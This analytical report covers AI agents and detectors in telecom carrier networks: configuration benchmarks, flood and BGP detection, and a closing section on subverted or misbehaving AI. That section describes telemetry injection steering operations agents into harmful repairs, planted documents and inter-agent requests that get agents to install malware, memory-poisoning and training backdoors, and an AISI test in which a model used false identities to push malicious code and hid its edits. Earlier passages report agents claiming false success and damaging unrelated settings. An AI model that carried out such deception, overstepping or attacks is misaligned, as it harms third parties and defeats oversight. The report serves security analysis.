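Liu and colleagues built 96 task templates from suppliers' manuals, tutorials and practice exercises, and varied the addresses and other details to make 480 tasks. The largest group, 41 templates, concerns BGP. Others cover routing inside a network and the private connections that carriers sell to businesses. The agents worked on small emulated networks running real router software. An agent passed a task only if the final network satisfied every hidden test. The researchers ran four models, each with step-by-step reasoning off and on, for 3,840 runs in all.

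| Model | Tasks passed, reasoning off | Tasks passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

Reasoning helped every model except the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-pro. With reasoning on, the model sometimes issued several actions at once, which the test did not allow, and then gave up after the error message. In 7.9 per cent of runs, it submitted the task without trying to configure anything. That failure has little to do with networking, and a better interface might prevent much of it.

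For a carrier, the worst outcome is that an agent reports success when the network is broken. DeepSeek-V4-pro did this in 3.3 per cent of runs with reasoning off. In about 12 per cent of runs, it got the network working but ran out of turns before submitting, which wastes time but does no harm. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on was far less reliable, as slightly more than half of the solutions it submitted were wrong.

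Some failures damaged parts of the configuration that the agent had no reason to touch. In one run, an agent replaced the assigned link addresses with its own scheme. In another, an agent asked to combine several routes into one announcement used a workaround from a different protocol and disturbed settings the network needed. Liu and colleagues do not count how often a change fixed one thing and broke another. Their tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so an agent could pass while leaking routes or cutting off a network outside the task. The best agent therefore finished without side effects at most 85.2 per cent of the time.

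An earlier benchmark, *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), gave much lower scores. It tested agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B on three jobs: planning data-centre capacity, repairing routing faults, and repairing the rules that govern traffic between software services. Only the routing job resembles a carrier's work, and Liu and colleagues describe NetArena's networks as having a single router. An agent succeeded if the network ended in the right state, and a separate safety score measured whether any step broke a constraint. Agents averaged 24 per cent correct across the three jobs, and the best scored below 60 per cent. On large, realistic problems, their average performance ranged from 13 to 38 per cent.

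NetArena's safety score flagged several harmful repairs. One agent assigned wrong addresses while fixing a route and broke working connections. Another deleted a running service. Small test sets can hide such risks. On 150 problems about service rules, two of the agents looked equally safe, but on 2,000 one was clearly riskier.

The low scores are partly due to a lack of training on the task. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 worked examples of capacity planning at every level of difficulty, and it got more than 96 per cent of problems right at each level. A version trained only on medium problems solved all the medium ones but failed on hard ones. Some learned optimisers have similar trouble with unfamiliar traffic.

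### Repairing larger networks

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) presents Cornetto, a benchmark that comes closer to the size of a national backbone. The researchers took the maps of real networks, generated a working configuration for each and introduced one to eight faults. The 231 scenarios cover networks of 20 to 754 nodes, averaging 86 nodes and 16,100 lines of configuration. On average, the faults altered less than half a per cent of the lines. The model received the map, the configuration files and a list of everything that no longer worked, and had to return a repair in a single response.

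The researchers then compared the repaired network with the healthy original using a verifier, a program that calculates where every router would forward traffic. It checked whether each router could reach the addresses it should and was blocked from those it should not. It also checked whether traffic passed through required routers and spread over the intended number of paths. A test that checks only whether messages arrive would miss some of the faults that matter most for security, such as traffic no longer passing through a required firewall, which users would probably not notice either.

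The two main scores are:

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

*F* is the number of broken properties that the repair restores, *U* is the number it leaves broken, and *R* is the number of healthy properties it breaks. If a fault breaks 100 properties and a repair restores 80 of them but breaks 25 others, the fix score is 80/125, or 64 per cent, and the regression rate is 25/125, or 20 per cent. A repair counts as fully successful only if *U* and *R* are both zero.

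| Model, single response | Fix score | Regression rate | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The best of the nine models fully repaired only about a quarter of the networks. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus differ on full success by about three scenarios out of 231, too few to rank them. Their regression rates differ more. Claude 4.5 Opus broke less, which a carrier might well prefer even though the model also restored less.

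The faults broke about 1,500 properties on average. In a scenario of that size, a repair with a regression rate of 8.6 per cent would break roughly 140 more. Models performed worse on larger networks. When there were several faults at once, models tended to find some of them and stop.

These models could not check their work. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, June 2026) used the same 231 scenarios to test agents that could open files as needed, edit them step by step and undo their edits. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, with a limit of 30 steps. Every model restored more and broke less than it did in a single response. The small open models improved most, with regression rates falling from as high as 34.2 per cent to below 6 per cent.

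Asadli and colleagues then let two of the agents run the verifier during the repair. GPT-5 mini's results show how each addition changed its behaviour:

| GPT-5 mini | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with verifier and all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

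Access to the verifier cut the damage by more than two-thirds, but it also lowered the fix score, perhaps because the agent became more cautious. At best, GPT-5 mini restored less than half of what was broken. Some damage remained even though the verifier reported new faults and the agent could undo its edits. The agents ran the verifier only two or three times per task and were not required to submit a clean result. The study gives average scores but no rate of full success, so it does not show how often such an agent would leave a network free of faults.

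### From simulated networks to a live backbone

Tests on a simulated network give good evidence of whether an agent understands router settings and how protocols interact, because a wrong setting on an emulated router usually has the same logical effect as on a real one. Asadli and colleagues' catalogue of faults also draws on real incidents, including Facebook's 2021 outage. Failures in these tests therefore deserve to be taken seriously, although some come from turn limits and formatting rules that a carrier could relax.

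Success in these tests is harder to generalize to real networks. Zhou and colleagues warn that a good score on an emulator does not make an agent ready for deployment, because real networks have missing measurements, mixed tools and undocumented dependencies. Liu and colleagues leave out congestion, delay, equipment from several suppliers and the brief disruptions while routers adjust to a change. Cornetto's verifier examines each network in one fixed condition, so a repair could pass with every link working and still leave a city without a backup route, which the carrier would discover only when a cable broke.

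The repair tests also give the model a list of broken properties, made by comparing the faulty network with a perfect copy of the healthy one. Engineers working on a live network rarely have such a list. They start from alarms and complaints, and the carrier may have no complete record of what the network is supposed to do.

None of the benchmarks combines realistic scale with realistic equipment. Cornetto has networks of up to 754 nodes, but it uses synthetic configurations and calculates how routers would behave instead of running their software. NetConfArena runs real router software, but on small networks, and *NetAgentBench* (2026), a similar test, describes tasks with four or five routers. Similarly, the tests of LMTE used recorded traffic on the small networks and synthetic traffic on the large ones.

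Trials on live equipment could fill some of it. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a review of agents for the fibre equipment beneath the routers, mentions field trials in which agents set up services and recovered from failures within minutes. It still places the whole field at an "early exploratory stage". A successful trial shows that an agent can do the job, but estimating an error rate requires results from many trials, including those that went badly.

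The published scores probably understate what the leading models of December 2026 could do with the same tools, because the tests used older or smaller models. NetArena's low scores came from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The three models that fully repaired the most networks in the Cornetto test, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, were about a year old by December 2026 and had to answer in one response. The June study added tools and a verifier but used smaller models. NetConfArena's DeepSeek-V4 models came out in April 2026. Scores also depended heavily on the model. In NetConfArena the weakest passed about 5 per cent of tasks and the strongest 85 per cent, and in Cornetto GPT-5.2 restored more than its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

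Agents that score higher on these tests would be less likely to cause outages by accident. But nobody falsified the inputs or tried to subvert the agents during the tests, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could withstand an attack. A more competent agent would also be more useful to an intruder who took control of it.

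## How well AI detects attacks on carrier networks

Carriers also use AI to detect attacks, mainly floods of hostile traffic, suspicious BGP announcements and intruders in the management plane. In published tests, the best detectors caught most floods and most known routing incidents, but there is much less measured evidence of how well they catch intruders. Hostile events are so rare that even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Staff can't investigate every alarm, so carriers increasingly rely on software to decide which ones to ignore.

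### Floods of hostile traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a target with traffic at once until its links or servers cannot cope. A backbone carries too much traffic for the carrier to inspect every packet, so its routers typically sample perhaps one in 1,000 and summarise the samples in flow records. Each record gives a flow's source, destination, duration, and number of packets and bytes. *FlowSentry* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that internet providers widely use these records to detect floods, but that routers collect data for a while before reporting it, which delays detection. The paper's system looks for signs of a growing flood in partial reports from several routers, and it cut the delay by up to 66 per cent in a simulated backbone.

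In *Unsupervised DDoS Detection in High-Speed Networks*, Chianfa, Miani and Zarpelão tested four detectors on flow records covering three confirmed attacks. The records came from transit providers, carriers that connect other networks to the internet. The best detector overall was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it only on traffic from before the attacks, giving it statistics for each second, such as the number of packets and the variety of source addresses. It rebuilds these statistics well when traffic resembles what it was trained on and badly when it doesn't, so a large error triggers an alarm.

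| Attack | Attack seconds caught | Ordinary seconds wrongly flagged | Flagged seconds that were hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests that filled a 10 Gb/s connection | 94.0% | 0.06% | 77.7% |
| 100 Gb/s flood spread over many addresses | 66.3% | 0.05% | 91.4% |
| Unrequested connection replies from other servers | 70.6% | 0.18% | 91.8% |

Although the detector missed a third of the attack seconds, it could have missed a smaller share of the attacks, because one alarm may be enough to alert staff. But the detector would probably do worse in live use. The researchers kept only traffic to networks they knew were under attack, while a carrier would have to watch every customer. They also ran the test offline and reported results for the best of several settings.

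Legitimate traffic can also surge and set off false alarms. LARGnet's *LARGflow* describes an old detector that raised the alarm when a large member of the network held its Wednesday video meetings. *DDoS Detection at the Scale of One Hundred Tbps* (Xiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in packets to one address at about 10 a.m. at the Chinese cloud company Tencent. A detector that checked only volume would have raised a false alarm, but the number of senders had not risen as it would in a real flood.

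An attacker can also spread a flood over hundreds of addresses, so that no single one receives a suspicious amount. *NetRadar* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares traffic to many servers at once, because attack scripts tend to send all of them similar traffic. In simulation, the detector was more than 94 per cent accurate. In the hardest cases, where hostile traffic made up less than a tenth of the total, it still identified 85 per cent of the targeted servers. But it relies on reports from the servers, which a backbone carrier usually doesn't run.

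After an alarm, a carrier can discard all traffic to the target, block only certain kinds of packet, or send the traffic through a scrubber, which removes hostile packets and returns the rest. *When DDoS Protection Starts Hurting Operations* (Rai, 2026) compares these options, drawing on experience protecting carriers in Nepal. Discarding everything takes under 30 seconds but also takes the target offline, which is what the attacker wanted. Scrubbing causes less damage but takes two to five minutes. Floods can grow much faster than that, and one attack on Tencent exceeded 900 Gb/s in three seconds. Tencent's system detects attacks in about a second and starts countermeasures automatically.

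### Suspicious BGP announcements

A BGP detector analyzes route announcements instead of traffic. BGPShield, the system Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *From Topology to Behavioral Semantics*, uses public records of the routes visible from about 40 points around the internet. It takes a snapshot of the path from each point to every block of addresses, then compares later announcements with it. Most changes are harmless, such as rerouting for maintenance or to balance load.

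BGPShield looks for suspicious route changes by comparing the networks on the old and new paths. A language model turns a description of each network's owner, country, size and business partners into a list of numbers, so networks with similar roles should get similar numbers. The system then scores how much the networks on the two paths differ. Replacing one large international carrier with another should score low, while a sudden detour through a small regional provider should score high. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm, groups related alarms into one event and identifies the networks that seem responsible.

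Zhao and colleagues tested BGPShield on data from 16 periods between 2008 and 2025 with publicly reported incidents, covering 1.3 billion route changes. It detected every verified anomaly, while an earlier system called BEAM detected 81 per cent. On average, fewer than 5 per cent of BGPShield's alarms were false. Three of the incidents happened after the release of the language models that BGPShield used, so the models could not have learned about them in training.

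BEAM detected all 18 incidents in its original evaluation but only 58 per cent of the 232 in a later test, so a perfect score on a small set of incidents should be treated with caution. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the later test for *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security*. They used language models to search 13 mailing lists where network operators discuss problems, and two experts confirmed the incidents. They did not include BGPShield in their comparison.

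Their own detector, RouteLLM, did better. It looks up which networks had announced an address block before, how the networks on the path are related, and whether a signed record supported the announcement at the time. The researchers trained it on 170 incidents, tested it on 79 others and repeated this with five different splits. On average it caught 88 per cent of the incidents and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the normal cases. General-purpose models without this training performed poorly; GPT-5, for example, identified 39 per cent of the incidents in a separate test.

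*Learning with Semantics* (Chen, Yin and colleagues) reports that BEAM also ran for a month at a large internet provider, where it found 497 true anomalies. Chen's 2024 slides on the same work give an average of 17.68 alarms a day, of which 1.65 were false. More than nine in ten alarms were therefore correct, an unusually good result on live data. But the provider had no complete list of hijacks and leaks, so the trial could not show how many BEAM missed.

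The mailing lists also leave out some of the most important cases, because operators report only the incidents they notice, and they are most likely to notice a diversion that cuts people off. A hijacker who intercepts traffic but still delivers it may draw no complaints. Detectors trained and tested on reported incidents may therefore be weakest at detecting this kind of interception.

After an alarm, staff usually check whether the new route has an innocent explanation. Operators at several internet providers told Liu and colleagues that the overwhelming majority of automated alerts need manual review, and that many turn out to require no action. *BEAR* (2025) proposes using a language model to write a report that explains the event to staff.

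### Intruders with valid accounts

A router accepts commands from an intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password, because the account is genuine and has permission to issue them. To find such an intruder, a detection system has to assess whether a permitted action makes sense at that moment.

A model that detects attacks on carrier networks analyzes login records, commands, configuration changes and traffic between management systems. SC Media's *How AI can help networks develop 'pocket presence'*, a commentary by the Nokia product manager Nelson Silva, describes the context it needs, including maintenance windows, regional working patterns, the usual procedures for lawful intercepts and the order in which staff normally do things. If an engineer's account copies the configurations of 50 routers, that is ordinary before a planned upgrade but more suspicious on a night with no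 planned work, especially if the account then logs in to a system it has never used.

Carriers' ordinary work makes attacks hard to recognise. Staff log in from several time zones and change settings while traffic is flowing, so almost any single action has a plausible explanation. Silva argues that intruders exploit this, and the Salt Typhoon hackers stayed inside carriers' networks for long periods. Models also have few confirmed intrusions to learn from. If an intruder is already present when a model learns what is normal, the model treats the intruder's habits as normal too.

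An attacker could be even harder to detect using a management AI's account than an engineer's. The AI may have good reason to log in to hundreds of routers at any hour, so the timing and number of the attacker's logins might not stand out. The monitoring system would have to compare the account's activity with the tasks the AI was supposed to be doing.

Staff also find it harder to decide how to respond to an alarm about an intruder than to one about a traffic flood. Locking an account may interrupt an urgent repair, and the intruder may have other ways in. Silva says Singapore's response to the hacking group UNC3886 took about 11 months because carriers could not take their systems offline to rebuild them.

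Silva's commentary gives no detection or false alarm rates, and Nokia sells products to carriers. Measured results for this task are hard to find, probably in part because carriers have good reason to keep administrators' logs private. The argument that AI can link suspicious steps across systems is reasonable, but a test on confirmed intrusions would be much stronger evidence.

### Ten hostile events among 10 million

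Suppose a carrier's systems record 10 million events, of which 10 are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It raises:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms, or about 10
- 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. More generally, if *h* is the share of events that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

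share of alarms that are genuine = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent would add an average of 0.1 true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

Chianfa and colleagues' results show the same effect on real traffic. In the test period for the web-request flood, 319 of the 139,800 seconds contained attack traffic. The autoencoder detected 300 of them and raised about 86 false alarms. Another method, an isolation forest, detected 289 but raised about 1,700 false alarms. It wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the ordinary seconds, but there were so many of these that just 14 per cent of its alarms were correct.

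RouteLLM also has a problem with false alarms when it classifies single BGP messages. Liu and colleagues tested it with about 1,000 normal messages for each hostile one, and it caught 92 per cent of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged 2.15 per cent of the normal ones. At that ratio, it would raise more than 20 false alarms for every true one. Liu and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of flagged messages were hostile, which does not fit those rates, perhaps because they used a different mix of messages for that calculation.

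### Deciding which alarms to ignore

Rai says an analyst used to spend 15 to 30 minutes on each flood alarm, checking the senders' addresses against several databases before deciding what to do. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 false alarms would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Chianfa and colleagues mention a detector at a Czech internet provider that flagged an average of 375 unusual events an hour for a month, more than even a large team could investigate by hand.

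One way to reduce false alarms is to combine alarms about the same event and wait for further evidence before issuing an alert. The flood detector in *SweepSketch* (2026) does this, and on eight hours of attack-free test traffic it reduced 1,164 initial alarms to 44. All 44 were still false, but they formed only 10 episodes on a single block of addresses.

Rai's team added a second check that uses information the detector lacks. When the detector raises an alarm, software looks up each sender's reputation and gives more weight to those that sent the most traffic. It also checks whether the packets look like a flood and how long the surge lasted. It then estimates the probability of an attack and recommends what the analyst should do. The calculation follows fixed rules, but Rai plans to replace them with a model trained on past alarms.

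In May 2026 the detector flagged traffic at 2.9 times its threshold. The follow-up check found that 99 per cent of it came from an email system belonging to Nepal's police, and that nearly all the packets belonged to established connections. The software estimated the probability of an attack at 9.4 per cent, and the traffic never went through the scrubber, which would have slowed it and might have broken connections. Rai reports that analysts now get an assessment in about 90 seconds and that noise has fallen by 50 to 60 per cent. These are an operator's own figures, and they do not include a count of attacks the software wrongly dismissed.

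In the 10-million-event example, suppose a follow-up model dismisses 99 per cent of false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of true ones. Staff would receive about 110 alarms instead of 10,000, and could check them all in under 30 hours at 15 minutes each. But the model would dismiss the other 9,900 or so, and on average these would include one real attack in every two batches of this size.

This makes the model's decisions about what to ignore very important for security. Someone who wastes time on a false alarm can report the mistake, but a wrongly dismissed attack is one log entry among thousands of correct dismissals. If staff checked 100 of the 9,900 dismissed alarms at random, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the attack. Someone who controlled the model could hide an intrusion by making it dismiss one more alarm, and an attacker might achieve the same result by feeding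 the monitor false data.

Mistakes can also spread from one model to the next through training data. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of RouteLLM on unverified public alerts instead of confirmed incidents, its accuracy fell from 94 to 67 per cent. A follow-up model trained on analysts' past decisions could learn to repeat their wrong dismissals. Rai's rules partly guard against this by preventing the software from labelling a sender a likely false alarm if its threat score is above a fixed level, however harmless the other signs look.

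### What carriers reported in December 2026

*America's telecom giants are holding off AI hackers — for now* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attempted attacks had increased but that older defences, such as stronger login protections, were still working. It draws on accounts that security chiefs at AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Lumen and the equipment maker Ericsson gave Axios in early December 2026. Before September, Comcast's team usually searched for possible intruders once or twice a day, but on one day in November it searched 13 times. Comcast's Noopur Davis said attempted intrusions had risen as autonomous hacking tools spread, and T-Mobile's Mark Clancy described more activity from less skilled hackers with powerful AI tools.

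Many of the attacks were still crude. Davis and AT&T's Rich Baich said they had not seen a matching rise in successful intrusions at their companies, and Ericsson's Mikko Karikytö saw relatively few reports of autonomous AI attacks on mobile networks. They know their networks well, but they also have reason to reassure customers. Their statements cover only the intrusions their companies have detected, and a quiet intruder with a valid account is the kind they are most likely to miss.

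Davis said the number of software flaws that AI was finding was hurting her team far more than actual incidents were. Two years earlier, T-Mobile had mobilised teams across the company for an especially urgent flaw about once a year, but by late 2026 it was doing so once or twice a month. It was also installing fixes during the holiday season, when it normally freezes changes to avoid outages. T-Mobile also uses AI to predict whether an update to network equipment might cause an outage.

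Automated response lags behind the hacking tools. Davis estimated that AI tools that reliably stop attacks and fix flaws by themselves could still be about a year away. Baich expected people to stay involved in some security decisions because AI systems can make things up. Tencent responds to floods automatically, but filtering traffic to one address is a narrow action that operators can quickly reverse. Shutting out a suspected intruder may mean disabling accounts that engineers need to keep the network running, so a false alarm could cause an outage.

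## Experiments and incidents in which AI was subverted or overstepped

Researchers have used false telemetry to steer operations agents into harmful repairs, planted instructions that made general-purpose agents install malware, and built models with backdoors. In 2026, AI models also attacked or interfered with outside systems even though nobody had tampered with the models. Very little of this evidence comes from telecom equipment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, identifies one study that tested telemetry manipulation directly on operations agents and notes that much of the other evidence comes from agents built for other work.

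Stolen credentials need the least laboratory proof, because break-ins at real carriers are better evidence than an experiment with an AI's account would be.

### False explanations in the logs

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could steer an AI agent by influencing its telemetry. The tests used three cloud applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. In each, an agent read logs and measurements, could run commands, and proposed a repair when an alarm went off. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-4.1.

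The attacker in these tests had no account, no inside knowledge and no access beyond the application's public interface. But applications often record part of a failed request to help engineers diagnose the fault. Pasquini and colleagues used failed requests to place a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "repair" in the telemetry. The surge of errors also set off the alarm that started the agent. Depending on the trial, the repair would install software from a source the attacker controlled, roll back to an old version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting.

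The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with GPT-4.1, which more often identified the log entries as nonsensical. The researchers used another language model to assess whether each repair matched the attacker's, and found no mistakes in the 20 assessments they checked by hand.

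The attack worked least often on the hotel service, where the researchers report a success rate of 82 per cent, although their count of 13 failures in 60 trials implies 78 per cent. Outsiders could influence only one kind of record there, and its format garbled their text. The amount of outside text that reaches the agent therefore matters, but the attack usually succeeded even with this limited access.

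The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections from public sources on the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool. None succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. These injections were meant to give the agent a new task, while the false explanations offered a quick way to finish the task it already had. Three prompt injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta, consistently missed the false explanations.

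The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. They often added accurate details that were not in the attacker's text, such as the exact software version the system was running. An engineer asked to approve the repair would see a plausible account that matched the equipment. The study scored only what the agents proposed, so it does not show how many harmful repairs a human reviewer would have stopped.

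Pasquini and colleagues proposed AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. During setup, software sends harmless marked text to the application and finds every telemetry field where it appears. It then builds templates for those records (84 for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop). In live use, the defence replaces the contents of each exposed field with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused hundreds of errors. Staff can still read the original records.

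AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the researchers repeated their trials, with little effect on the agents' normal work, but they did not design new attacks to get around it. The defence can also fail if the setup misses an exposed field or if a record has no regular structure. It does not protect against a malicious tool from a supplier or false text in other material the agent reads.

The agent designs have much in common with what carriers are building, such as China Mobile Henan's fault-handling system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry in general as a channel that an adversary can write to, which is not specific to cloud software. The 90 per cent figure is much less likely to apply to backbone networks. A public website accepts requests from anyone and records some of their text, while a backbone router mostly reports counts, temperatures and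 the state of its links. Outsiders would have fewer places to leave an explanation, and customers' fault tickets may be a more likely route than the routers' own logs. An intruder who already controlled one router could falsify much more.

### False measurements in a routing plan

An optimiser doesn't process written explanations, but a wrong number can distort its plan just as badly. In the earlier two-link example, the best plan for 90 Gb/s fills links of 100 and 40 Gb/s to about 64 per cent each. If a false report gives the smaller link a capacity of 100 Gb/s, the optimiser sends 45 Gb/s over each link, calculating that both will be 45 per cent full. That load is actually 112.5 per cent of the smaller link's capacity, so at least 5 Gb/s of traffic cannot get through.

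The false report has to be quite large to do this. If it gives the smaller link a capacity of *c*, the optimiser sends

90 × *c* / (100 + *c*)

over that link. This exceeds the true capacity of 40 only when *c* is more than 80, so the report has to more than double the real figure. A report of 60 would fill the link to 84 per cent, which removes much of its spare capacity without cutting anyone off.

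A carrier could catch the larger error fairly easily. Its inventory lists the link's true capacity, and the router's counters would show dropped packets on a link that the plan expected to be less than half full. To hide the error, the attacker would have to falsify several measurements so that they agreed. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends comparing independent signals in this way as a defence for agents too.

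This is only arithmetic, and a real optimiser may have limits that reject a sudden change. But Devraj and colleagues found that non-malicious differences in measurement could overload links by 30 per cent, which suggests that some traffic engineering systems have little protection against bad inputs.

### Planted instructions and trust between agents

Prompt injection succeeded much more often against agents that could run any command. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) built agents on 18 models available by July 2025 and tried to make each agent install malware on a test machine. They sent the request directly, hid it in a document the agent would look up, or had another agent pass it on after reading such a document.

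| How the request arrived | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| In a message from the attacker | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The percentages are therefore shares of models, and the chance that a single attack succeeds is lower. The most effective version of the hidden-document attack worked on 77.8 per cent of the models, and the most effective request from another agent worked on all of them.

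Ameur and colleagues' survey of telecom agents quotes lower figures for these attacks: 41.2 per cent for direct requests, 52.9 per cent for documents and 82.4 per cent for requests between agents. These figures, which match 7, 9 and 14 models out of 17, seem to come from an earlier version of the study. Requests between agents were the most effective in both sets, but their lead was much smaller in the newer one.

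Every model that ran the malware from a document also answered the user's original question correctly, so the victims would have had little reason to suspect anything. Five models identified a direct request as malicious and carried it out anyway.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the hidden request when they read it in a document but obeyed when another agent made it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The test's design may explain part of the result. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it had less evidence that anything was wrong because it received the command without the pushy language that had surrounded it in the document.

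The researchers also gave three of the models a tool meant only to check whether another machine responds, a routine task in network operations. Direct requests and poisoned documents still worked because the tool let extra commands through. Requests from another agent failed because the second agent passed on only the address to be checked. When the researchers switched to a tool with more options, requests from another agent worked again on all three models.

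These results differ from those of Pasquini and colleagues, whose tests of ordinary prompt injection all failed, even though both teams tested GPT-4o. This may be because the teams used different injections and Lupinacci and colleagues needed only one success in as many as 18 attempts. The agents also had different jobs. A command that appears in an error log for no obvious reason may look more suspicious than one in a document that the agent has chosen to consult. Prompt injection probably has no single success rate that a carrier could plan around.

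For carriers, the greatest risk in these tests is that a document can influence an agent that can act. China Telecom Guangdong's system draws on a knowledge base, and Deutsche Telekom's MINDR uses several agents. If an agent that reads manuals and tickets cannot change anything itself but can send requests to one that can, restricting the first agent's permissions offers less protection than it appears to. A carrier's system could do considerably better than those tested, because the tests used short security instructions and no additional filters, and the models were more than a year old by December 2026.

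AI agents have also shared resources with one another outside an attack experiment. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, one agent, which nobody had compromised, left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

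A backdoored agent behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, sets off hidden behaviour. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes several ways to create one. In one, AgentPoison, researchers planted harmful examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base and tuned them so that a trigger would retrieve them. Another, MINJA, worked without direct access to the memory by using ordinary-looking queries that led the agent to store the harmful records itself.

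Neither attack alters the model, so the backdoor could remain even if a carrier checked or replaced the model. Lupinacci and colleagues cite an experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which a tiny number of planted texts was enough to make a system give the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question up to 97 per cent of the time.

In the BadAgent experiments, other researchers put the backdoor into the model by training it on malicious data, so that a trigger would make an agent misuse its tools. Lupinacci and colleagues object that this requires access to the model's internals, which an outsider usually lacks. The objection is weaker for telecoms, where a supplier may train a model specifically for network operations, because an employee of the supplier or an intruder in its systems could have that access.

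The survey describes a backdoor attack that targets an agent's intermediate reasoning, making it use an unsafe tool but still complete the task correctly. A network agent with this backdoor could repair a fault correctly while sending the router's configuration through a tool that an attacker monitors. Tests that check only the result would miss this. Liu and colleagues' configuration benchmark, for example, checks the final state of the network, so such an agent could get full marks.

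Random testing is also unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appeared in one of every million ordinary tasks, a carrier that tested an agent on 10,000 such tasks would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and an attacker could choose a rarer one.

A hidden loyalty would be broader than a backdoor with one trigger, because the model would secretly serve the interests of a particular person, company or state in many situations. In the closest demonstrations that Lupinacci and colleagues review, one agent added "Adidas" to every search for sneakers, and another always chose the same translation service. These experiments show that someone can train a preference into an agent that is still useful. They do not come close to training an agent to recognise an unexpected opportunity to help a foreign intelligence service and to behave well whenever an auditor is watching, which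 would be far harder.

None of these experiments tampered with an AI that manages a carrier's routers, and none gives any sign that someone has planted a backdoor in a model a carrier already uses. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because a working backdoor would produce few complaints.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it had seven models try to break into a simulated network in a total of 122 runs. AISI left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took almost all of them.

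| Model | Runs | Runs that went beyond the test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

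According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed. But the agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agent to stay away from real people, because that instruction had not seemed necessary.

The nine runs out of 43 do not amount to a 21 per cent rate of misconduct for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions of such models have. The agents also did not try to break out of the isolated machines they ran on.

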